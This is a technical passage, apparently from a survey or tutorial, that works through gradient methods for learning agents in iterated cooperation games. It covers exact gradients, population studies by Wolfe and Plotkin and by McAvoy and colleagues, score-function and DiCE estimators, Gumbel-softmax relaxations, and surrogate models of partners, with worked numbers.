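The vector v satisfies v = ρ + γPv, because a round's value is its payoff plus the discounted value of what follows. Let a prime denote the derivative with respect to one of the agent's parameters. Then v′ = γP′v + γPv′, and solving for v′ gives v′ = γ(I − γP)⁻¹P′v. By the product rule,

dJ/dθ = (1−γ)(p₀′)ᵀv + γfᵀP′v, where fᵀ = (1−γ)p₀ᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹.

The first term is the effect on the first round, and the second covers all later rounds. The vector f holds the discounted share of rounds that end in each outcome.

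For a single probability xₛ, the second term becomes γfₛgₛ, where

gₛ = yₛ(v_CC − v_DC) + (1−yₛ)(v_CD − v_DD)

is the gain from cooperating instead of defecting after outcome s. In the example this gain is 0.22 after every outcome. Half the rounds end with the partner cooperating, so raising the agent's probability of cooperating after those rounds has derivative 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.099. The derivative for the rounds after a defection is the same. The derivative for x₀ is 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.022.

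A program that treats p₀ as a constant leaves out that last number, which is small here. The omission matters more if both players use tit-for-tat, because a cooperative first move echoes back and forth for the rest of the game. The derivative for x₀ is then (γb − c)/(1 + γ), or 0.21 in this example. Meulemans and colleagues point out that both p₀ and P depend on the policies, and they use automatic differentiation for both.

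As γ approaches 1, J approaches the plain average payoff per round, and the first round usually stops mattering. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) notes that the long-run outcome frequencies are unique for the vast majority of strategy pairs. Two tit-for-tat players are an exception, because their average payoff depends on how they started, however long they play. Wolfe and Plotkin avoid such cases by keeping every probability between 0.001 and 0.999.

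### The partner's reciprocity sets the sign

Wolfe and Plotkin simplify the undiscounted game further with their two-parameter strategies, called reactive because they depend only on the other player's last move. Let the agent play (p₁, q₁) and the partner (p₂, q₂), with p for the reply to cooperation and q for the reply to defection. The degree of reciprocity, r = p − q, is how much likelier a player is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. The agent's average payoff is

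π = [b(q₁r₂ + q₂) − c(q₂r₁ + q₁)] / (1 − r₁r₂).

Let X be the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates and Y the share in which the partner does. Then π = bY − cX. The partner cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and with r₂ added to that after a cooperation, so Y = q₂ + r₂X. Substituting gives

π = bq₂ + (br₂ − c)X.

Each extra unit of cooperation costs the agent c and brings back br₂. Raising either p₁ or q₁ makes the agent cooperate more, so both derivatives have the sign of br₂ − c:

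- ∂π/∂p₁ = (br₂ − c) · Y / (1 − r₁r₂)
- ∂π/∂q₁ = (br₂ − c) · (1 − Y) / (1 − r₁r₂)

The agent uses p₁ after the partner cooperates, which happens in a fraction Y of rounds, and q₁ in the rest. Dividing by 1 − r₁r₂ accounts for feedback, since a change in one player's behaviour changes the other's, which in turn affects the first player's.

Suppose b = 1, c = 0.5 and the agent plays (0.5, 0.5):

| Partner | r₂ | br₂ − c | Y | Agent's payoff | Both derivatives |
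|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

The agent should cooperate more with one partner and less with the other, even though both cooperate equally often and it earns the same from each. Because the return comes one round later, discounting changes the condition for cooperating to γbr₂ > c. For a tit-for-tat partner, r₂ = 1, so the condition is γ > c/b, the same threshold as for the continuation probability.

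Because the payoff is linear in X, gradient ascent against a fixed reactive partner can't get stuck at an inferior local maximum. It leads to full cooperation if r₂ is above c/b and to full defection if r₂ is below c/b. If r₂ equals c/b, the agent earns bq₂ whatever it does, and game theorists call such a partner an equalizer.

With general memory-one strategies, the gradient can point towards more cooperation after some outcomes and less after others. LaPorte and colleagues computed the gradient at 6,561 strategies, each playing against a copy of itself, with b ten times c. All four components were positive at 1,424 strategies and all four were negative at 3,269. Nearly all the rest had mixed signs. When both copies kept following the gradient, 1,835 starting points led to full cooperation, 1,375 to full defection and 387 to equalizers. The other 2,964 ended elsewhere on the boundary of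 the strategy space. Some of the cooperative endpoints are only local optima, so a player could still gain by switching to a very different strategy.

### Why two learners often end up defecting

The exact gradient includes all the partner's reactions during the game, but it treats the probabilities that produce those reactions as fixed. A naive learner follows this gradient even when the partner is learning too.

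Suppose the partner at (0.9, 0.1) in the example is also a naive learner. The agent at (0.5, 0.5) has r₁ = 0, so the partner gets nothing in return for cooperating, and both of the partner's derivatives are −0.25. With a learning rate of 0.2 for both players, the agent becomes more cooperative for seven steps and reaches about (0.63, 0.66). By then the partner has dropped to about (0.49, 0), which puts r₂ below 0.5, and both players' gradients point towards less cooperation.

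The partner's reciprocity made the agent cooperate, but the partner's own gradient did not account for this. A high r benefits a player by changing how the other player learns, and the exact gradient leaves that effect out.

Random starting points make cooperation even less likely. If p and q are uniform between 0 and 1, r exceeds 0.5 with probability one in eight, and both players start above 0.5 with probability one in 64. Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs of naive learners with exact gradients and γ = 0.96. Their game is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 points subtracted from each player's payoff every round, so steady cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2. The learners averaged −1.98. Because the gradients were exact, sampling noise can't explain the failure to cooperate.

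*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reports similar results. Ordinary policy gradient stays close to the lowest possible level of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It does better in the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, but still reaches cooperation from only 27% of starting points.

### 2,500 learners

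In an October 2026 study, Wolfe and Plotkin test whether a large population does better than a pair. They simulate 2,500 learners with b = 1 and c = 0.5, starting from uniformly random reactive strategies. At each iteration, every learner plays all the others and takes one step along the average of its exact gradients against them. In one version all learners have a learning rate of 0.2, and in the other the rates vary between 0.01 and 0.39 with the same average.

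When the rates are equal, the population ends at always-defect and earns almost nothing, but when they vary, it approaches generous tit-for-tat. This strategy always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which is one half here. With varied rates, payoffs are about 0.499 per round, against a maximum of 0.4995.

In both populations, p and q fall at first, because against a uniformly random population both derivatives are negative for every strategy, even tit-for-tat. Fast learners soon reach the lowest values of both. Once most of the population defects, the gradient lowers mainly q, because a learner whose partners almost never cooperate almost never uses its p. Against a population that always defects, q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners who began with a high p have barely changed when most of the population starts defecting, so their forgiveness,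 q, then falls while their p stays high.

Eventually every q reaches its minimum, and what happens next depends largely on the distribution of p. The varied population has a lower average p by then than the equal one, but its highest values are higher. The few learners with high p matter because of the echo term. For a learner with r = 0.9, one partner with r = 0.9 pushes p up about as hard as 39 partners with r = 0.2 push it down. For a learner that always defects, one such partner offsets only about two. Highly reciprocal learners therefore raise one another's p first, and the defectors follow once there are enough reciprocators for cooperating to increase their reward.

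Wolfe and Plotkin tested whether this stage is decisive by switching the learning rates when the populations reached it. The population that began with varied rates still became cooperative after they gave everyone the same, sufficiently low rate, and the one that began with equal rates still ended in defection after they gave it varied rates.

In the varied population, every learner has reached the maximum p by step 5,800, and forgiveness then drifts toward one half. If forgiveness rises too far, r falls below c/b and a learner can increase its reward by exploiting others. A few learners begin to do this, and the rest respond by forgiving less. At step 25,000 one learner is still exploiting the others, although a longer run with a reduced population suggests that this learner slowly returns to cooperating.

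Wolfe and Plotkin prove only parts of this story:

- **From the unforgiving stage to defection.** They prove that the population reaches always-defect if its distribution of p satisfies a certain inequality. The equal population doesn't satisfy it on arrival but does by step 1,900.
- **From the unforgiving stage to cooperation.** A second inequality guarantees convergence to tit-for-tat, but only if q stays at its minimum. In the full model q rises, and the varied population leaves this stage before it meets the condition.
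- **The endpoint.** Among populations with p at its maximum, only the one concentrated at generous tit-for-tat has zero gradient in q for everyone.
- **Recovery.** If all learners share one strategy with r below c/b and one sufficiently small learning rate, they never return to generous tit-for-tat.

The evidence for the main result, that varied learning rates lead to cooperation, therefore comes from simulation. So does the evidence that populations with varied rates recover when random disturbances move learners in different directions. They recovered in all 500 trials, while populations with equal rates never did. Varied rates don't lead to cooperation at every ratio of b to c. Adding a little random noise to the updates also brought a population with equal rates close to generous tit-for-tat, though two learners with noisy updates still ended in defection.

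### Changing partners

An earlier study, *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021), got cooperation with equal learning rates by changing who plays whom. It simulated 1,000 learners with memory-one strategies. In its prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each game lasts 10,000 rounds on average, but the program uses the exact formula instead of simulating the rounds. After each game, both players take one small gradient step.

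When the learners kept the same partner throughout, most pairs ended near mutual defection. When they drew a new partner at random before each step, average payoffs first fell and then rose to 3, with the whole population cooperating. This resembles what happens in Wolfe and Plotkin's varied population, where most learners become defectors, but a few near tit-for-tat survive and make cooperation worthwhile for the rest.

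| Study | Partners at each step | Learning rates | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAvoy and colleagues | The same one | Equal | Near mutual defection |
| McAvoy and colleagues | A new random one | Equal | Full cooperation |
| Wolfe and Plotkin | Everyone, averaged | Equal | Always-defect |
| Wolfe and Plotkin | Everyone, averaged | Varied | Near generous tit-for-tat |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the cooperation in the earlier study to its brief encounters, and their noise experiment suggests that randomness helps. But McAvoy and colleagues also calculated that an infinite population with reactive strategies, where chance averages out, comes close to full cooperation. The two studies also use different payoffs, and the main starting distribution in the earlier one puts more learners near the extremes, including tit-for-tat. Neither study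 tests these differences separately.

Changing partners isn't always better. In the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players must settle on whose preference to follow, fixed pairs came close to the best average payoff, while the mixed population struggled to coordinate. The outcome also depends on the starting strategies. Two unconditional cooperators learn to defect, while two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating, even though both pairs cooperate fully at the start. If everyone begins by always defecting, changing partners doesn't help, because nobody responds in a way that would reward cooperation.

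In all these simulations, each learner's gradient is correct for the strategies its latest partners had when they played, but it contains no term for how those partners will learn. The reciprocators that rescue cooperation kept their high r because they learned slowly, started near tit-for-tat or met the right partners. Their gradients included no reward for making others more cooperative. To include that reward, an agent must also differentiate through its partner's next update. Foerster and colleagues do this with the same value formula.

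## Random and discrete choices

The exact formula for two memory-one players works because each round has only four outcomes to average over. Agents with longer memories or more partners have far too many possible histories to average over exactly. With two yes-or-no choices per round, 50 rounds allow about 10³⁰ different episodes, so a program has to sample some of them.

Sampling a choice between cooperation and defection breaks the pathwise gradient. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and the agent cooperates if u is below p. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the action only if u falls between them, which happens in about one episode in 100. In the other 99, the action and reward stay the same, so the derivative is zero.

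The hundredth episode contains the whole effect. Let cooperating cost c = 1, and let the partner reply with a gift worth b = 3, with probability 0.9 if the agent cooperated and 0.1 if it defected. The expected reward is

J = −p + 3 × [0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)] = 0.3 + 1.4p,

so its derivative with respect to p is 1.4. When a higher p flips the action, the agent gains 1.4 on average, and a 0.01 chance of this adds 0.014. But the backward sweep measures slopes within an episode and misses jumps between episodes, so it returns 0.

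*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* gives the general condition under which a program can differentiate each sample and then average the derivatives, which is that the reward must be a continuous function of the parameter for every fixed random draw. Randomness alone does not prevent this, as the earlier example of a mean plus normally distributed noise showed.

### Crediting an action with a later reply

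Suppose one parameter θ sets the probability of cooperating, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) uses this form for its learners. At θ = 0, the agent cooperates half the time and dp/dθ = 0.25, so the derivative of J with respect to θ is 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35. The score-function estimator estimates this derivative from sampled episodes.

Write x for the agent's action, y for the partner's reply and R(x, y) for the agent's total reward. If π is the agent's policy and ρ the partner's, then

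J = Σ π(x) · ρ(y|x) · R(x, y),

where the sum runs over the four possible episodes. Only π depends on θ, so

dJ/dθ = Σ (dπ(x)/dθ) · ρ(y|x) · R(x, y).

A program can't sample from this sum directly, because dπ/dθ is not a probability. But dπ/dθ equals π times the derivative of log π, which puts the probability back:

dJ/dθ = Σ π(x) · ρ(y|x) · (d log π(x)/dθ) · R(x, y).

This is the average, over episodes, of the reward times d log π(x)/dθ, a quantity that statisticians call the score. The partner's policy ρ appears in the formula, but its derivative doesn't. At θ = 0 the score is 0.5 if the agent cooperated and −0.5 if it defected:

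| Agent | Partner's reply | Probability | Reward | Score × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Gives | 0.45 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Cooperates | Refuses | 0.05 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Defects | Gives | 0.05 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Defects | Refuses | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.35, as it should be. The agent gets credit for the partner's reply because gifts follow cooperation more often than they follow defection.

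Single episodes are noisy, though. The standard deviation of the last column is 0.67, almost twice the derivative, so it takes about 370 episodes to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the derivative. Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward can reduce the noise without changing the expected estimate, because the score averages zero. With the average reward of 1 as the baseline, about 165 episodes are enough.

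In a longer game, unrelated later rewards add more noise. Suppose the agent has 100 more meetings, each of which gives it 3 or 0 with equal chance, regardless of its first action. The required number of episodes then rises from 165 to about 46,000, even with a baseline. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) points to two estimators for yes-or-no choices, ARM and DisARM. Both reduce the noise by pairing random draws with their mirror images, and both remain correct on average.

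The estimator can also credit an action with later changes in the partner's policy. Meulemans and colleagues extend the episode across the partner's learning updates and derive an unbiased gradient estimator that doesn't need access to the partner's policy or learning rule.

### Graphs with random nodes

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* extends the derivation to any program that mixes random and deterministic steps. Some nodes of its graphs are ordinary functions and others are random draws whose probabilities depend on earlier nodes. The derivative of the expected total reward is the average of two sums:

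- For every random node that θ reaches without passing through another random node, multiply the score of the sampled value by the sum of the rewards that it influences.
- For every reward that θ reaches through functions alone, take the ordinary derivative.

A random node therefore blocks the backward sweep, and anything downstream of it can be discontinuous or unknown. In the two-round game, the agent's own action blocks the sweep, so the partner can be a black box.

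This changes if the agent acts deterministically and only the partner is random. Suppose the agent donates a = 0.4, and the partner returns a gift worth 3 with probability 0.8a. The first random node on the path is now the partner's reply, so the estimator uses the score of that reply, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to a. When the partner gives, the score is 1/a = 2.5. The gift's estimated contribution to the gradient is therefore 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 in the 32% of episodes with a gift and 0 in the rest, or 2.4 on average. Subtracting 1 for the donation itself gives a gradient of 1.4. The agent can compute this only if it knows how the partner's probability of giving depends on the donation.

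Implementations usually compute the estimator by differentiating an artificial objective called a surrogate loss. This objective sums the log-probabilities of the sampled actions, each multiplied by the detached sum of later rewards, and adds any rewards that depend directly on θ. Its first derivative with respect to θ is the desired estimate, though its value has no useful interpretation.

### Second derivatives and DiCE

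Differentiating the surrogate loss twice gives a wrong answer. This matters when an agent differentiates through a partner's gradient step, because that step already contains a first derivative. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues solved the problem in *DiCE* (2018) by multiplying each reward by the factor

exp(log p − detached log p),

where p is here the probability of the sampled actions that could have influenced that reward. The two logarithms are equal, so the factor is always 1 and the objective keeps its value. The backward sweep treats the second logarithm as a constant, so the derivative of the factor is the factor itself times the score. Since the factor survives each differentiation, the next one can act on it again.

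For a single action with log-probability L and reward R, primes denoting derivatives with respect to θ, the two objectives give:

| | First derivative | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss | R · L′ | R · L″ |
| DiCE | R · L′ | R · (L″ + L′²) |

In the two-round game at θ = 0, L″ is −0.25 and L′² is 0.25 for both actions, and the average reward is 1. DiCE gives an average second derivative of 0, which is correct because p is steepest at θ = 0, so its second derivative is 0 there. The surrogate loss gives −0.25. If the reward were 10 higher in every episode, the true second derivative would still be 0, but the surrogate loss would give −2.75.

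One repair is to treat the first estimate as a new reward and build a second surrogate loss from it. Foerster and colleagues show that this also fails if the reward depends directly on θ, for example through a bonus for keeping the policy random. In their toy case, a coin lands heads with probability θ, and the reward is 1 − θ for heads and 1 + θ for tails. The expected reward is 1 + θ − 2θ², so its second derivative is −4, but the rebuilt surrogate loss gives −2. The true second derivative contains the product of the reward's derivative and the score twice, and detaching the reward removes one copy. From the third derivative on, the repair fails even if the reward doesn't depend on θ directly.

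DiCE's estimates are still noisy. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with 100,000 samples, they correlated at 0.999 with the exact first derivatives and 0.97 with the exact second derivatives. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) notes that the original has no baseline for higher derivatives and works only with sampled rewards, and proposes a successor that addresses both problems. Neither method helps an agent that needs only a first derivative, since the surrogate loss already gives the same estimate.

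### Replacing a random action by its average

If the partner's policy is available in differentiable form, ignoring its slope seems wasteful. One way to use the slope is to replace the random action with its average, so that an agent with a 10% chance of helping makes a steady donation of 0.1. The graph is then smooth and has no sampling noise, but the partner's average reply to a random action generally differs from its reply to the average action.

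The partners in Lin and colleagues' experiments show how large the difference can be. Their smooth version of Stern Judging rates a donation x to a recipient with reputation y at

½ × [1 + tanh(5(x − 0.5)) · tanh(5(y − 0.5))].

For a recipient in perfect standing, y = 1, the rating is close to 0 for small donations, rises steeply around one half and levels off near 1. Suppose that another agent later gives the donor an amount equal to its rating. With b = 3 and c = 1, the results are:

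| Chance of helping, or steady donation | Average rating if random | Rating if steady | dJ/dp if random | dJ/dp if steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.92 | −0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.92 | 6.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.92 | −0.48 |

The random agent always gains by helping more often. But gradient ascent on the averaged version leads to no donation from any start below about 0.17, and to a donation of about 0.83 from any start above it. Averaging is harmless only if the reward is linear in the action. When donations are continuous, as in most of Lin and colleagues' experiments, the steady column describes the actual game and this problem does not arise.

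### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

Jang, Gu and Poole, in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), keep the randomness but soften the choice. For two actions, the method works as follows:

1. For each action, draw a number u between 0 and 1 and compute the noise g = −log(−log u), which has a Gumbel distribution.
2. Add the noise to the log-probability of the action. Choosing the action with the larger sum would select each action with exactly the right probability, but this choice still jumps.
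3. Instead of choosing, divide both sums by a temperature τ and apply the softmax function, which exponentiates the two results and scales them to add up to 1. Cooperation gets a share a between 0 and 1, and defection gets the rest.

With two actions, the share simplifies to a = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = (θ + g_C − g_D)/τ and the subscripts stand for cooperation and defection. This special case is the Gumbel-sigmoid. The noise doesn't depend on θ, so the backward sweep can pass through a, with slope a(1 − a)/τ. At θ = 0 and a noise difference of 0.5, the temperature has these effects:

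| Temperature τ | Share of cooperation a | Slope of a in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

At a high temperature, every action is close to one half, whatever the agent's probability of cooperating. At a low temperature, the actions are nearly all-or-nothing. Most slopes are then close to zero, but draws with z close to zero have slopes of up to 1/(4τ), which is 2.5 at τ = 0.1. The gradient therefore depends on a few rare draws and becomes noisy. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training, but not to zero.

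The relaxed gradient is exact for the relaxed game but is a biased estimate of the real game's gradient. Suppose the partner in the two-round game gives with a probability that rises linearly from 0.1 to 0.9 as a goes from 0 to 1. The true derivative at θ = 0 is then 0.35, while the relaxed derivative averages 0.30 at τ = 0.5 and 0.23 at τ = 1. Against the Stern Judging recipient at p = 0.1, the relaxed derivative at τ = 0.5 is 0.17, almost the same as the true derivative for that recipient, so the temperature alone doesn't determine the bias.

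The relaxation also has to specify how the partner would respond to actions that nobody takes in the real game. If the partner has only ever faced full cooperation or full defection, its past behavior gives no evidence of how it would respond to a = 0.73, so the gradient depends on the response the program assumes.

### Keeping the real action

The straight-through version rounds a to 0 or 1 in the forward run, lets the partner respond to the rounded action, and uses the slope of the soft action only in the backward sweep. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature usually reduces this method's bias and raises its variance. However, *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) proves that some bias can remain no matter how low the temperature is.

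Under Stern Judging, for example, the backward sweep now multiplies by the partner's slope at 0 or 1, where the rating curve is almost flat, and misses the steep rise in between. By this calculation, donating slightly more raises the later gift by only 0.20 per unit of cost, so the straight-through gradient points toward less cooperation at every temperature and every p.

He and Wu prove that, for common discrete variables, no method that uses only slopes at the sampled values can be right for every differentiable function. Their estimator, Fini, is exact for polynomials up to a chosen degree, and its weights on the slopes have the least variance of any estimator with that property. For a yes-or-no choice, its second-order version averages the partner's slopes at 0 and 1. This is exact if the reward is a quadratic function of the action, but against Stern Judging it still has the wrong sign.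 He and Wu's bound on the bias grows with the lowest-order derivative that the polynomials don't match, so it allows large errors when a rule is this steep. In their experiments on sequence, image and topic models, none of which included partners, Fini matched or beat tuned alternatives.

*GradInf* (2026) describes an ideal estimator as fast, correct on average and low in variance. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) attributes the score-function estimator's high variance to using the reward's size but not its slope. The last column below gives each method's average estimate of dJ/dθ for the Stern Judging example at p = 0.1, where the true value is 0.17.

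| Estimator | Bias | Variance | What must be differentiable | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score function or DiCE | None | High, and grows with unrelated rewards | The agent's own log-probabilities | 0.17 |
| Average action | Depends on how curved the reply is | None from the agent's choice | The partner's reply to fractional actions | −0.04 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.5 | Disappears as τ approaches 0 | Grows as τ falls | The partner's reply to fractional actions | 0.17 |
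| Straight-through, τ = 0.5 | Can remain at any τ | Grows as τ falls | The partner's reply, at the real actions | −0.08 |
| Second-order Fini | None if the reward is quadratic | Least weight variance for its degree | The partner's reply, at the real actions | −0.07 |

Gradients from the score-function estimator are therefore a useful reference for checking the others, even if they are too noisy for training. Jang and colleagues found that the relaxation clearly outperformed the score-function estimator when a network had to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, with an error of 59.0 against 73.1. In that task, everything after the random choice was a neural network with known slopes. In a game, the slopes after a choice are known only if the agent has good models of its partners.

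### A prisoner's dilemma with discrete actions

Lin and colleagues test the relaxation in a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as McAvoy and colleagues' game: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one player defects. After each round the two players rate each other. One agent learns, using the Gumbel-sigmoid at τ = 0.5, and its two partners follow fixed rules. Over 10 training runs with different random seeds, its average payoff per round was:

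| Partners | Payoff per round | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| One ProudCoop and one that always defects | 2.47 | 0.25 |
| Two that follow Stern Judging | 3.62 | 0.12 |

The second result is higher than the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 because the agent sometimes defects against a cooperating partner and collects 5 before its reputation suffers. To average 3.62, it must do this in at least 31% of rounds, even if its partners never defect.

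In the first result, if the agent meets the two partners equally often, it must exploit ProudCoop in at least 47% of their rounds together to earn its payoff of 2.47 per round. Always cooperating with ProudCoop and defecting against the defector would earn only (3 + 1)/2 = 2. ProudCoop is easy to exploit because it decides by its own reputation, not the agent's, so the agent can defect against it and keep it cooperating by giving it good ratings. Lin and colleagues instead describe the result as close to mutual cooperation, and say the agent praises ProudCoop enough to make it cooperate while refusing to help the defector.

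Training with the relaxed gradient thus produced profitable behaviour in a discrete game, even though the gradient is biased. The reported payoffs may somewhat overstate typical performance, since Lin and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run. They tried only one temperature and did not compare the relaxation with a score-function estimator. Their method beat DPG, DDPG and TD3 in the continuous donation game, but these standard methods all use deterministic policies with a learned estimate of future reward, so that comparison doesn't show how an unbiased estimator would do in the discrete game.

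## Partners whose policies are hidden

A partner's reply to one gift doesn't show how it would reply to a larger one. In the two-round game with b = 2 and c = 1, suppose the agent gives 0.5 and gets 0.4 back. The agent should give more if the partner returns 80% of every gift, but less if the partner returns 0.4 whatever it receives. To tell these policies apart, the program needs the partner's policy, or a good imitation of it, as a differentiable function.

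### Training sender and receiver together

The easiest way to get the partner's function is to train both agents in one program. DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning) did this in 2016 for agents that send each other messages. The messages are continuous during training, so the computation graph runs from the sender's network into the receiver's. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that the receiver updates its critic, a network that estimates future reward, and passes the resulting derivative back to the sender. The sender therefore learns to send messages that help the receiver predict the receiver's own reward. This also serves the sender when the two share one reward, but if their interests differ, the sender learns to serve the receiver's interests instead of its own.

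The 2023 paper keeps the channel open but differentiates the sender's own reward through the receiver's policy, and calls the result the signaling gradient. (Yue Lin is also the first author of *The Reciprocity Gradient*, which extends the idea from one receiver to chains of ratings.) One of its tests is a standard example from economics. A professor writes letters for students, a third of whom are strong, and a company decides whom to hire. The company gets 1 for hiring a strong student and −1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor gets 1 for every hire. The average rewards per student are:

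| Professor's letters | Company hires | Professor | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | The strong students | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Praise for all strong students and half the weak ones | Everyone praised | 2/3 | 0 |

DIAL led to honest letters, which are best for the company. The signaling gradient and an ordinary policy gradient, which is a score-function method, both ended in the first row. They reached the third row only after Lin and colleagues added a constraint that the company must not do better by responding as if it had received a different message. This constraint requires an estimate of the company's rewards. The derivative through the company made no difference in this one-step task. The signaling gradient did help in a second task, where the sender guides a receiver around a grid over many steps.

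Computing it requires the receiver's policy during training. The paper's justification is that training can use a simulated receiver, and that the trained sender should then be able to persuade any rational receiver.

An ordinary policy gradient is unbiased for the sender when the receiver's policy is fixed. The paper argues that it is biased because its formula does not contain the receiver's action. But as the two-round game showed, the score-function estimator already accounts for an action's effect on the partner's reply, without using the partner's derivative. The signaling gradient adds a second term, which differentiates the receiver's action probabilities through the message and so counts the same influence twice. If both terms are exact, their sum is twice the true gradient and has the same direction. The extra term may reduce noise, but it doesn't correct a bias.

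### Teams that act in a fixed order

*Backpropagation Through Agents* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar derivative in teams. Within each time step, the agents act in a fixed order, and each one observes the actions of those before it. The backward sweep runs from the later agents' action probabilities to the earlier agents' actions. All the policies are available during training, and all the agents have the same reward. The derivatives pass between agents only within a time step, and a learned estimate of future reward accounts for later steps.

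Here the double counting can change the direction of the gradient. Suppose each unit of the first agent's action lowers the team's reward by 1, and the second agent's response raises it by 0.8. The true derivative is −0.2. The score-function term already gives −0.2 on average, since it includes the second agent's response. The formula then adds a "peer learning" term for that same response, which contributes another 0.8 and brings the total to 0.6. As a result, the first agent learns to take more of an action that lowers the team's reward.

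The method still matched or beat the alternatives in most of the StarCraft, simulated-robot and football tasks, with five runs per task. It also found the best outcome in two small matrix games where the other methods found worse ones. In one game, the players get 11 if both choose A but lose 30 if one chooses A and the other B. However, a version without the backward derivatives also found the best outcome once Li and colleagues enlarged the inputs that represent earlier actions. So the matrix games don't show that agents need the backward derivatives to coordinate.

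### Derivatives between language models

Yang, Alrabah and colleagues (2026), in *GBC*, take derivatives across the boundaries between language-model agents, but for a different purpose. The agents pass text to one another, and the method tries to find out which of them caused an error. It works as follows:

1. The program measures how sensitive the probability of one agent's output is to each token, a word or piece of a word, in the text that it received from earlier agents.
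2. It combines these sensitivities into one weight per earlier output and keeps only the link with the largest weight.
3. A written description of the error, such as a list of wrong and missing predictions, goes back along the remaining links.
4. GPT-4 reads the resulting trails and rewrites the agents' prompts.

The language models' parameters never change. The program doesn't differentiate the error description or any reward, so the derivatives only rank the agents by influence. Two of the four formulas for the weights drop the sign, so they can't distinguish a helpful influence from a harmful one.

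On a benchmark of dialogues about hotels, trains and similar bookings, the score for tracking what users wanted rose from 28.9 to 54.4 for a system built on Qwen-3-32B, compared with 44.4 for a single Qwen agent. With the same formula, the score for completed dialogues fell from 57 to 7 for a system built on Llama-3.3-70B. Yang and colleagues report that this formula was one of the two best at identifying the relevant agents for both models, so good attribution doesn't guarantee good prompts. On a second benchmark, of customer-service tasks in retail, the Qwen system's score rose from 13.0 to 24.3, slightly above the single agent's 22.6. The main comparisons don't include a version in which GPT-4 rewrites the prompts without the attribution step, so it is unclear how much the derivatives contribute.

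| Method | What it differentiates | What it needs from partners | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | The receiver's estimate of its reward | Their networks, during training | Sender and receiver |
| Signaling gradient | The sender's own reward | The receiver's policy, during training | The sender |
| Backpropagation Through Agents | The team's shared reward | All policies, during training | The whole team |
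| GBC | The probability of an agent's output | The language models' internals | Nothing; GPT-4 edits prompts |
| Reciprocity gradient with surrogates | The agent's own reward | Their public behaviour | The agent, and its models of partners |

### Fitting a partner from its behaviour

An agent with interests of its own has little reason to open its policy to others. Lin and colleagues therefore fit surrogates, which here are differentiable models of the partners (and have nothing to do with the surrogate loss of the score-function estimator). Training repeats these steps:

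1. **Play.** The agent plays a few real episodes and records who met whom, along with everyone's gifts, ratings and reputations.
2. **Fit.** For each partner it trains two small networks on recent records, one to predict the partner's gifts and one to predict its ratings. Both minimise the squared error.
3. **Freeze.** It stops changing the surrogates' parameters, though derivatives can still pass through them.
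4. **Replay.** It runs the recorded meetings again in the same order. The surrogates produce the partners' gifts and ratings, and the agent's current policies produce its own.
5. **Differentiate.** It adds up its own rewards in the replay and computes their gradient in one backward sweep.
6. **Update.** It takes one gradient step, then returns to step 4. After a set number of updates it goes back to real play.

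In the main experiment, the agent makes 50 updates between rounds of real play and repeats this cycle 200 times, for a total of 10,000 updates from only 1,000 real episodes.

The surrogates remove the need for access to a partner's policy, but they require a lot of public information. Every rating is visible to all future partners, and the surrogates' inputs have to match the information that the partners' rules use. The paper is inconsistent about which interactions the agent has to observe. In the main text, each surrogate learns only from the agent's own meetings with that partner, while the printed algorithm records every public interaction.

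The fitting step makes the surrogate's outputs accurate, but the backward sweep uses its slopes, which can still be wrong. If the agent in the two-round game always gives 0.5, a surrogate that returns 0.4 for any gift fits the data perfectly. Its slope is zero, so the agent learns to give less. The agent has to vary its gifts for the surrogate to learn the correct slope of 0.8.

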